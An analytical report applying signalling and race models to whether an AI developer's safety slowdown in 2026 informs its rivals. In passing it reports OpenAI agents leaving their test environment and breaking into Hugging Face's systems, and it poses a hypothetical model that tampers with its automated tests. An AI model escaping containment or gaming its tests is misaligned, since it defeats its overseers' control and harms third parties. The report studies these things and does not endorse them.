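# Does an AI developer's safety slowdown warn its rivals of danger?

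## What rivals see when an AI developer slows down

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the best available capability. Only a handful exist, and they compete for the same customers and researchers. Occasionally one of them withholds a finished model or delays training the next one, and gives safety as its reason. A slowdown is any deliberate cut in the pace of capability work, meaning work that makes models able to do more. A release hold is a narrower decision to keep a finished model from the public while development continues. Either act may protect people directly. Other developers may also take it as a sign that the technology they are all building is dangerous, depending on what they can see and how they interpret it.

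On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, postponed its next large training run from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident or specific concern lay behind the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A researcher at a competing company who read this learned that the run would start at least six weeks late, but not whether Anthropic's staff had seen something alarming in their newest models, whether they were so far ahead that six weeks mattered little, or whether the run would have slipped anyway. In this report, the "leader" is the developer that slows down, whether or not it is ahead, and a "rival" is any developer that watches and must decide how to respond.

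### The developers and their methods

The best-known frontier developers are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also compete. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a developer three months ahead would lose half its lead by delaying six weeks. Amodei has a reason to make his concession look large, however. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, puts the American lead over China higher, especially if the worry is that Chinese developers would push the frontier forward themselves.

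AI developers that trail the leaders get some of their speed from the leaders' work. For example, they can "distil" a leader's model by training their own model on its outputs. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal. A rival that relies on the leader in this way could slow down after the leader does without inferring anything from the leader's slowdown.

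An AI developer may slow down at a stage of training that the public never sees. Models go through two main stages. In pretraining, the model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data; UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in September 2026 that older safety policies focused on the deployment of finished models and not on their development. He said OpenAI now writes an explicit safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead, before each RL run that it expects to raise capabilities a great deal.

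Developers also use their models to do AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human involved. Anthropic has not reached that point. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and concluded in November 2026 that its models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the gain to AI, chiefly AI assisting human researchers, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. So a developer can now move AI models, as well as people, from one kind of research to another.

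### What a developer can slow, and who can tell

Public release is the easiest thing to observe, since customers know whether a model is on sale. Holding a model back also has an obvious financial cost. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, posted an argument in June that developers recoup a significant fraction of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competition reduces margins. But outsiders can notice a hold only if they know that the model exists, and an unannounced hold looks the same to them as an unfinished model.

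Internal use is harder for rivals to see. A developer can use a model for its own research without selling it. The METR investigation described three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026, and another dating back to 2022. A rival reading Anthropic's product pages would not have found any of them, and would not notice if Anthropic stopped using them. Anthropic has promised to wait fourteen days before it uses each new frontier model for capability research, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical piece by a working programmer, objects that the company has not said that anyone checks whether it does.

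Training runs take place inside data centres, on schedules that developers keep private. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody will see the run begin. A paused RL run is probably even harder to detect than a late pretraining run, because it changes an existing model and outsiders have no timetable to compare it with. Outsiders do have some evidence of a delay, because Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed that a pretraining run was delayed by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Tech Trenches doubts nearly everything else about the announcement but counts the disclosure as a reason to believe that some schedule changed.

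Rivals find it hardest to observe a change in what a developer's researchers and AI agents are working on. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, monitoring and related teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to secure its systems. These figures come from the companies themselves. Moving people leaves some evidence in job titles and gossip, but moving software agents leaves almost none, because a company can change their instructions without hiring or dismissing anybody.

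Even a look inside the company would not settle everything. AI Futures Project argues that most research will probably mix safety with capabilities, and that a regulator trying to separate them would know less than the company and face real ambiguity. For instance, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. The group would prefer to avoid the distinction by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the computing power they set aside for safety. A company that used that computing power for capability research would pay for the work and then share the benefit with every competitor.

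METR's investigation gives some idea of what an outside checker would need. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its list of materials, which included headcount, the computing power used for training, spending on AI agents over time and about fifteen interviews with key staff. Records like these could reveal a shift of labour from capabilities to safety. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give others a roadmap for going faster.

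A developer's own account is weak evidence, even if the developer is honest. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who check safety practices from within. According to thezvi, the companies have withheld some of the promised access to protect their intellectual property. For now, rivals learn that a leading developer has moved research labour towards safety from the developer's own announcement, which they have little means of checking.

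### Five ways to read a slowdown

A rival may conclude that the leader found a hazard, a property of a model or of its training that could cause serious harm. If the rival builds its own systems in similar ways, they are likely to have the same hazard, and it should search its models for the fault, add safeguards and perhaps postpone a comparable training run. If the leader made a mistake of its own, the rival has little reason to change anything. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who expects that one developer's stopping would make it easier for others to stop. He adds that the case for stopping alone depends on how dangerous the situation is, so a rival would still have to be persuaded of the danger.

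The same announcement can also lead a rival to speed up. When a developer says a model is too dangerous to release, a competitor may learn that a capability it hadn't known was possible can be built, and try to match it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A rival that believes him also learns that Anthropic had a lead. McCandlish's worry about a roadmap rests on a similar idea. An announcement can both warn of danger and reveal a useful capability. For example, skill at breaking into computers is hazardous, but a competitor may also want it for its own security products.

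A developer may also appear to slow down because it has run into technical trouble. In 2024 Bloomberg ran an article, excerpted in Willison (2024), with a headline about leading AI companies struggling to build more advanced models. Anthropic had removed wording about a forthcoming model, Opus 3.5, from its website. A spokesperson called this a marketing decision, and Amodei still planned to release the model but would not commit to a date. Commercial pressure can look like a slowdown too. In December 2025 OpenAI was reportedly shelving work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant and moving staff to ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten its model on key benchmarks (*AI Roundup 147*). Neither company cited safety. But shelved projects and transferred staff look much the same from outside whatever the cause, so a rival may suspect that a leader who does cite safety is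 hiding a failed training run or a shortage of money. The rival would then release sooner, court the leader's customers, and leave its own safety work unchanged.

A rival may instead suspect that the developer is bluffing, by staging the slowdown or exaggerating the danger, to make competitors slow down or to win some other advantage, such as rules that small companies cannot afford to follow. The investor Michael Burry took this view of the September 2026 calls for restraint. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes him calling them self-serving and suggesting that talk of danger is useful publicity before a stock-market listing. A year earlier David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), the journalist who reported that accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety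 concerns*, disagreed and judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were sincere. Tech Trenches sets out a calendar in which each of the year's warnings falls close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits that it cannot prove anyone timed them. The calendar is weak evidence, since a company that launches products this often will nearly always have a launch close to any warning. People can also profit from warnings they sincerely believe. A rival that suspects a bluff keeps training and lobbies against the proposed rules, though it may still agree in public, because doing so commits it to little.

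Finally, the rival may learn nothing new from the slowdown. Competitors train similar models by similar methods and have scares of their own. Altman backed Amodei's call within days, but OpenAI's own agents had already left their test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infobae observes that Altman's new emphasis on risk during training matches the lesson of that incident. A rival that learns nothing new carries on with what it had already planned, which may itself be a slowdown.

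### What rivals say and what they do

These predictions overlap, so a rival's conduct does not reveal which reading it adopted. A company that carries on at full speed may think the leader is in trouble or bluffing, or it may believe the warning but fear being left behind. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi also quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes the American developers as feeling locked in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would do better if all held back but each does better by going on. (Irving denies that they are in one.) A company that slows down may have learned from the leader, or both may have reacted to the same incident. It may also want to attract recruits. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.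 If he is right, a rival can copy a safety measure to help it hire people, without thinking the technology any more dangerous than before.

Public statements are common but are weaker evidence of a slowdown. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* contrasts these endorsements with the first days of October, when Anthropic put a new model on general sale, OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface and Google announced a workplace agent. These launches don't necessarily contradict the endorsements, because a model on sale in October had finished training earlier and Altman had said that pacing did not mean stopping. Outsiders can see launch dates more easily than any other part of a developer's work, but can infer little from them about how fast it is training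 its next model.

A company's beliefs are also hard to pin down because its people disagree. AI Futures Project recounts that over 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, while their employers went on competing. Executives speak to investors, regulators and possible recruits at the same time. OpenAI said in November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The best evidence that a rival had heeded a warning would be a dated internal record that explains a change, such as a test added or a run postponed in the week after a leading developer's announcement, but companies seldom publish such records.

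## When slowing down proves that a danger was found

A leader that has found a hazard may want its rivals to slow down, but so may a leader that has found nothing, because it would gain from their delay. Both will claim that the danger is real, so rivals need another way to tell them apart. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied this kind of problem in hiring. He asked how employers can pick out able workers when they can't observe ability and every applicant has a reason to claim it. He answered that employers can learn from what applicants do, as long as able people find it easier to do than others.

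### The job-market model

In Spence's main example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able worker is worth 1. Either can get education, which in the example doesn't improve their work. A less able worker spends y in money, time and effort to get y units of education, while an able worker spends only y/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of education is able, and pays those people 2 and everyone else 1.

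Suppose the employer sets the bar at 1.5 units. A less able worker who clears it earns 2 but has spent 1.5, which leaves 0.5, so they do better to skip education and take the wage of 1. An able worker spends only 0.75 and is left with 1.25, so they get the education. Each group does what the employer expected, so the employer has no reason to revise that expectation. Any bar between 1 and 2 works too. If it were below 1, the less able would also clear it, and if it were above 2, the able would skip education.

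Spence calls the difference in cost his critical assumption. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was. A costly signal is an act that informs observers because a sender would not benefit from it unless the hidden fact were true. The name is a little misleading, since a large cost is not enough. If a company gives up a billion dollars by slowing down, its rivals can infer that it found a danger only if a company that had found none would have kept the money.

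Even a difference in cost may not be enough to make a signal work. Spence imagines that workers can buy only one or three units of education. One unit costs the less able worker no more than the extra wage, so it fails to keep them out. Three units would cost the able worker 1.5 to gain 1, so they wouldn't buy them. He also describes markets in which employers learn nothing from education because everyone buys it to avoid looking incompetent. Safety delays could end up the same way if developers came to announce one before every large launch.

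Education can also signal one ability well and another poorly. Similarly, a developer far ahead of its competitors gives up less by waiting than one with competitors close behind, so a slowdown may be good evidence that a developer is ahead without showing much about whether it has found a hazard.

Employers eventually see how well each worker performs and correct their beliefs, but rival developers may never find out whether a hazard was real, particularly if the leader fixes it quietly. They could therefore go on misreading slowdowns for years.

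### Why rivals discount the leader's word

The leader could simply tell its rivals what it found. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when an informed speaker and a listener want different things. In their model, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the information falls in.

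To see why, suppose that danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and that rivals want their own caution to match it. The leader wants them to be 10 points more cautious. If rivals believed exact reports, a leader that measured 40 would report 50. Rivals would learn to subtract 10, the leader would add more, and soon rivals could learn nothing from the figures.

Rivals can still believe a coarser report, in which the leader says only whether the danger is "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). They set their caution at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". When the danger is exactly 30, the leader wants caution of 40, which is equally far from both. Below 30 it prefers the response to "low", and above 30 it prefers the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie. But rivals learn very little. If the leader wanted 25 or more extra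 points of caution, no dividing line would keep it honest, and rivals would ignore the report.

How much rivals can learn from what the leader says therefore depends largely on how far its interests differ from theirs. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, a speaker can reveal everything when both sides want the same outcome, but talk conveys nothing when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The notes also mention speakers whose wishes do not depend on the facts. A leader that wants its rivals to slow down whether or not there is any danger is one of these. It will say whatever produces the most caution, so rivals have no reason to believe it. They might more readily believe a leader that would suffer from an accident at another company, for instance because the public would blame the whole industry.

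*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus falls somewhere between the two, because false statements in it carry legal risk. That risk makes a claim that a training run was late more believable to rivals. It does much less to support the stated reason for the delay, since it would be hard to prove in court that a company had no safety concerns.

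### How long a bluffer would hold out

If a developer's words don't convince rivals that it has found a danger, the length of its slowdown might. Suppose, using invented figures, that slowing down costs any developer $1 billion a week from losing sales and falling behind rivals. A developer that has found a hazard also avoids $0.6 billion a week in expected harm, such as accidents, lawsuits and departing customers, so its net cost is $0.4 billion a week. If rivals believe the warning and hold back, the developer gains $3 billion, whether or not it has really found a hazard.

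A bluffer comes out ahead only while its costs stay below $3 billion, which limits it to three weeks. At $0.4 billion a week, an honest developer can continue for 7.5 weeks before its costs reach the same amount. Rivals could therefore believe any slowdown that lasts at least four weeks, because a slowdown that long would be worth the money only to an honest developer. The minimum length that rivals require must fall between three and 7.5 weeks for a slowdown to serve as proof in this way.

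| Length of slowdown | Developer that found a hazard | Ordinary bluffer | Bluffer whose run had already failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | gains $2.2bn | gains $1bn | gains $2.2bn |
| 5 weeks | gains $1bn | loses $2bn | gains $1bn |
| 9 weeks | loses $0.6bn | loses $6bn | loses $0.6bn |

The last column gives the results for a developer that would have been delayed for most of that time anyway, for example because its chips arrived late or a training run failed and it has to start again. Calling the delay a safety measure then costs it only $0.4 billion a week, the same as the honest developer pays. This bluffer can afford a slowdown of any length that the honest developer can, so no length proves that a danger was found.

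What a developer gains from being believed matters as much as what the slowdown costs it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It concludes that spending money up front would do little to reassure them, because an aggressive state has more to gain from being believed than a restrained one and would willingly match the spending. Developers could differ in the same way, since an honest leader would use its rivals' pause to make repairs, whereas a bluffer might use it to take their customers. If restraint were worth $8 billion to the bluffer and still $3 billion to the honest developer, bluffing would be profitable for up to eight weeks, longer than the honest developer could afford to hold out. A company that expected AI to make it vastly richer might consider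 even those sums trivial.

The result also depends on when rivals stop holding back. The example treats their restraint as a one-time gain for the leader, but they might hold back only as long as the leader does. If each week of restraint is worth $0.7 billion, a bluffer loses money from the start, so even a short slowdown proves that a danger was found. If each week is worth more than $1 billion, a bluffer can keep up the slowdown indefinitely. In either case, a longer slowdown proves no more than a short one.

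### How far a rival should change its mind

Rivals rarely know one another's costs well enough to be sure that a slowdown proves danger. They can still estimate how much more likely a slowdown is when there is danger than when there is none. They can then update their belief that there is danger using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader's newest model has a serious hazard. It expects the leader to slow down 70% of the time if the hazard exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. In 100 such situations, 20 would involve a real hazard and produce 14 slowdowns. The other 80 would produce 8 slowdowns. So 14 of the 22 slowdowns would follow a real hazard, and a rival that sees one should raise its estimate from 20% to 64%.

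Now suppose that the leader is 50% likely to slow down when nothing is wrong, because chips are short or because it hopes for favourable regulation. The 80 harmless situations now produce 40 slowdowns, so only 14 of the 54 slowdowns follow a real hazard, and the rival's belief rises to just 26%. Being more careful would help an honest leader only a little. Even if it slowed down every time it found a hazard, the rival's belief would reach only 33%, because the leader would still have other reasons to slow down, which it may be unable to rule out. A slowdown is strict proof of danger only if the leader never slows down without it.

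Rivals will also disagree because they start with different estimates of the chance of danger. With the original chances of 70% and 10%, a rival that began at 5% would end at 27%, and one that began at 50% would end at about 88%. Engineers whose own models have recently alarmed them will probably take a competitor's slowdown more seriously than engineers who have seen nothing alarming in the past year, and both groups may be reasonable.

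A leader that doesn't slow down also provides some evidence. On the original figures, it would continue at full speed in 6 of the 20 dangerous situations and 72 of the 80 harmless ones, so the rival's estimate of the chance of danger should fall from 20% to about 8%. But this assumes that the rival would have noticed a slowdown. If outsiders notice only half of all slowdowns, seeing none lowers the estimate only to about 15%. Seeing one still raises it to 64%, provided that outsiders are equally likely to notice a slowdown whatever its cause. Secrecy about training schedules therefore weakens the evidence from seeing no slowdown more than the evidence from seeing one.

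All of these percentages are about faults in the leader's model. A rival that thinks its own model has an even chance of sharing any such fault would put its own risk at 32%. What the rival should do about a risk of that size is a separate question.

### Promises, deposits and money already spent

Delay is only one way to gain credibility. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two methods that national leaders use in a crisis. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, and they can't recover that money whatever happens next. They can also tie their hands by making a public commitment, in which case voters will punish them only if they break it.

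Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these methods differ in whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and in whether the cost depends on what the sender goes on to do. These differences allow two more methods, which he called instalment costs and reducible costs. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

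CSET's examples of sunk costs include large investments in facilities for testing AI models. Weeks of training time that a developer has already given up are also a sunk cost. They have the weakness described above, because a bluffing developer may lose little by giving up that time, or may have more to gain from being believed.

Instalment costs fall due later, whatever the sender does. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost. For AI, CSET suggests long-term checks on AI systems and tools that track how data centres use their chips. An open-ended slowdown also counts, since the developer bears its cost week by week. But Quek points out that a sender may stop paying. When a developer announces a three-month pause, it has not yet borne any of the cost, so a rival that has to plan its own training that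 week is relying on a promise.

Public promises are CSET's main example of tied hands, and Anthropic has already tried a large one. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that in September 2023, when Anthropic was worth around $4 billion, it promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with published goals on which it grades itself. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

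Alternatively, Anthropic may have meant the promise in 2023 and changed its mind as it and its competitors grew. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem: a signal that is honest when sent can still mislead if the sender's aims later change. The difference between the two explanations matters little to a rival. Anthropic expected to survive breaking the promise, so the penalty was too small to make the company keep it. A contract or a law with heavy fines would bind a company more tightly than a policy it can rewrite.

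Reducible costs are payments that the sender can recover later by following through. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but would suffer fewer losses in a war, which Quek argues makes its threat to fight more believable. CSET's examples for AI include investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can inspect. A developer that has found a hazard needs that research to fix it, so it recovers more of the cost than one that has found nothing. This kind of difference makes a signal credible, although a bluffer would also recover some of the cost if customers preferred the better-understood model.

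Patell and Guest discuss a more direct version, in which a country places assets in escrow and recovers them only if it keeps its commitment. A developer could similarly back a warning with a deposit that it gets back only if outside examiners confirm the hazard. The earlier bluffer, whose training run had already failed, stood to gain $1 billion from a five-week slowdown. If examiners catch half of all bluffs, any deposit above $2 billion would make this bluff lose money on average. If they wrongly reject one honest warning in ten, an honest developer can afford to leave up to $10 billion. A deposit of $5 billion would therefore deter the bluffer but not the honest developer, which no length of delay could do. Without a deposit, the examiners' verdict would be much weaker evidence, because they would confirm half of the false alarms. Patell and Guest concede that such arrangements have little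 precedent, and a company short of cash might be unable to raise the deposit even if the danger were real.

Observers may not respond to signals as the theory predicts. Quek ran experiments in December 2017 with 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. He set the cost of the threat at nothing, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and asked how likely the country was to carry it out. With sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands, a small cost was no more convincing than none, and only a large one made people believe the threat. With reducible costs, even a small cost helped. In an earlier experiment he describes, people with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave way just as often without the signal as with it.

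These participants were members of the public judging an imaginary country, and a threat is about what the sender will do, not about a fact it has discovered. Engineers at a rival company might be better at interpreting a technical warning. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a delay of a week or two would convince anyone, even where theory predicts that it should.

Real acts also tend to mix several kinds of cost. Slantchev (2005) observes in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops is expensive but also makes victory more likely. He shows that bluffing can be worthwhile when one act does both, though not in models where a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands. A developer that moves engineers from capability work to security gives up some progress, but banks and governments may also be more willing to buy its product. Spence similarly argued that if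 education improves people's work enough to cover its cost, everyone will get it and employers will learn nothing from seeing it. A safety measure is therefore less useful as a warning the more business sense it makes.

### Whether a full halt would settle it

A fictional news report published online in 2026 gives an extreme example of a costly signal. In it, Anthropic stops training new models, with no date for resuming, but keeps selling the ones it has. The company loses perhaps $150 billion to $250 billion of its value, and politicians who had ignored warnings about AI begin to listen. The story's argument is that nobody would give up so much money for publicity. Fiction is not evidence of how people would really behave, and the author mainly wanted to dispute the belief that a halt by one company would achieve nothing. But the argument can be checked against the examples above.

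A bluffer would not spend $200 billion to win $3 billion. A chip shortage might explain a delay of some months, but is unlikely to explain a decision to stop training altogether. On the same invented figures, however, an honest developer would give up the pause after 7.5 weeks. A greater danger would justify a longer pause, but the developer would stop indefinitely only if continuing to train threatened at least $1 billion of harm a week, or if the people in charge cared about something besides the company's finances.

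Anthropic's leaders say they take the dangers of AI seriously. A long halt would be good evidence that they mean it, but rivals would still have to judge whether they were right about the danger. A very cautious company might stop on weak evidence. If it was 70% likely to halt when a hazard was real and 30% likely when it was not, a rival that had put the chance of a hazard at 20% would raise its estimate to only 37% after seeing the halt. A halt by a company that had always dismissed such fears would be far more persuasive, but such a company is also the least likely to stop.

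The size of the loss can also mislead rivals. The informative loss is the one executives expected and accepted when they made the decision, which may have been much smaller than the one investors later suffered. A sceptic within the story suspects that the company wants regulations that will freeze the industry while it is ahead. If those rules were worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the company, even an enormous sacrifice could be a bluff. But that plan would be reckless, because rivals could keep training during the years governments take to write rules.

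Timing is a bigger difficulty, because a ten-day halt looks the same as a permanent one for the first ten days. A bluffer can start training again as soon as its rivals have reacted. In the story, the halt becomes expensive within two days because investors panic. But real investors would panic only if they already believed that the halt would last, so their losses would result from the company's credibility as much as add to it.

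A halt also stops a company's main work, which few hazards would justify, so a leader that found an ordinary hazard would take a smaller step. Suppose that a leader would halt in 5% of dangerous situations and never in safe ones. A halt would then prove that there was danger, but rivals would almost never see one. If they initially put the probability of danger at 20%, seeing the leader carry on would lower their estimate only to about 19%. If they also learned to dismiss anything short of a halt, they would miss the smaller warnings that honest developers can realistically give.

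The fictional company says only that its safety techniques are not yet adequate for models this capable. One reader of the story thought that a real developer would stop only if something specific had frightened it, and would publish as much of that as it safely could to convince other specialists. Another worried that the company would soon be unable to pay for the computing power its safety research needs, though the author guessed that research on existing models would cost much less than training new ones. The first reader's point is stronger, because a company can lose $200 billion without showing its competitors what to look for. If they know which test its model failed, they can run the same test on their own models.

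## Why a rival that believes the warning may still press on

A rival can accept that the leader found something dangerous and still find it in its own interest to keep training. The fault may exist only in the leader's model. If the rival's model has it too, the harm may fall mostly on people outside the rival company. Even if the rival would suffer the harm itself, it may decide that a chance to overtake the leader is worth the risk.

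### Whether the danger reaches the rival

Whether rivals' systems are likely to have the same hazard depends on how it arose. Suppose the leader rewarded a model for passing automated tests, and the model learned to tamper with the tests. Rivals that train their models the same way should worry. If instead an engineer had left a test computer connected to the internet, rivals would only need to check their own settings. If the leader slows down without explaining why, its rivals must guess which kind of fault it found.

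Some hazards come from capability itself. A model that can break into computers is dangerous whoever trained it, but a rival six months behind may not have built one yet. The rival could fully believe the warning and still conclude that it has six months before the warning applies to its own models. It would then have reason to prepare safeguards now and perhaps to stop later.

A rival that does share the hazard will also ask how much of the harm it could avoid by stopping. Lawsuits and departing customers mostly hurt the company that caused the accident, but a large enough disaster would hurt its competitors too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them have at stake. Each developer gets the full benefit of going faster but bears only part of the added danger, so it goes faster than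 the developers would jointly choose.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a catastrophe would strike everybody and the winner of the race takes nearly everything. In that case, the size of the risk doesn't affect whether a company delays. Intuitively, a company that expects somebody else to take the risk anyway would lose the prize by stopping and would still suffer the disaster. This reasoning fails if the company is the only one still racing, because stopping would then remove the danger. The paper also finds that well-designed private liability can deter companies from deploying unsafe systems.

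### The rival's decision in numbers

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a rival, stopping is worth 0, and the rival loses 200 if it presses on and its own model has the hazard. While everyone races, it has a 30% chance of winning, so racing is worth 30 before counting the danger. A 15% risk of losing 200 would cancel that out, so the rival should stop if it thinks the risk is higher than 15%. Once the leader slows down, the rival's chance of winning rises to 60% and racing is worth 60, so it should stop only if it thinks the risk is higher than 30%.

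In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the chance of a hazard in the leader's model was 20% before the slowdown, 64% after a convincing one and 26% after a doubtful one. If the rival holds these beliefs and thinks there is a 50% chance that its own model shares any such hazard, it faces a risk of 10%, 32% and 13% respectively.

| Situation | Risk to the rival | Expected prize | Expected loss | Value of pressing on |
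|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10% | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Doubtful slowdown | 13% | 60 | 26 | 34 |
| Convincing slowdown | 32% | 60 | 64 | −4 |
| Convincing slowdown, 40% chance of sharing | 25.6% | 60 | 51.2 | 8.8 |

Only the convincing slowdown stops the rival, and only barely. If the chance of sharing the hazard is 40%, the rival carries on, though it believes the warning just as firmly. After the doubtful slowdown, the rival is a little more frightened, but pressing on is worth more than three times as much to it as before. A leader that slows down without convincing anyone may therefore speed up the race.

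If the rival had learned of the danger some other way while the leader kept racing, it would have lost 34 on average by pressing on. The slowdown also tempts the rival to press on, and most of the warning's effect only offsets that temptation.

That temptation depends on how long the leader waits. A brief pause might raise the rival's chance of winning only to 35%, in which case a risk of 17.5% would be enough to stop it. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, a leader can pause alone for about twelve months before its follower overtakes it. That figure largely follows from an assumption about how quickly the follower catches up. Still, a six-week delay would give such a follower only a small part of the time it needs. But a brief pause may not convince the rival that there is any danger, and there may be no length of pause that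 would convince rivals without also tempting them to press on.

A rival can also search its own model for the fault before deciding whether to stop. Suppose the search costs 20 in money and lost time and always finds the fault if it is there, and the rival stops only if it finds it. After the convincing slowdown, searching is worth about 21 to the rival, compared with a loss of 4 from pressing on without searching. With a 40% chance of sharing the hazard, searching is worth about 25 and pressing on is worth 8.8. In the other two situations, the search isn't worth its cost. So a warning that fails to stop a rival may still lead it to look for the fault, and outsiders who watch only for paused training runs would miss this response.

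All these results depend on how much the company thinks it could win or lose. If the prize were worth 150, the rival would stop only if it put the risk at 45% or more, and even the convincing slowdown would leave its estimate well below that.

### Racing when everyone knows the risk

The rival in the example is uncertain about the danger, but companies may race even when they know exactly how great it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this in a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster.

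A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds the other team winning. A team with an enmity of 1 minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.6. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the second team could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth almost 0.5 to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth only 0.4, so it would overtake. The chance of disaster would then be about 50% instead of the 20% the leader had intended. The leader foresees this and chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster.

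Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race usually becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about capabilities. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. When capabilities are public, a team with a competitor close behind cuts safety to stay in front. But if enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, the race can be safer when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

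This matters because a safety slowdown may reveal to rivals how advanced the leader's AI is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to races in which a team with a small lead can still lose through bad luck. They found that when capabilities are revealed, competitors race less hard if they discover they are far apart but cut safety sharply if they discover they are close together. On balance, making capabilities public increases the danger only if even a small lead nearly guarantees victory. By this logic, an announcement that a model is too dangerous to release might discourage a company two years behind but spur on one two months behind.

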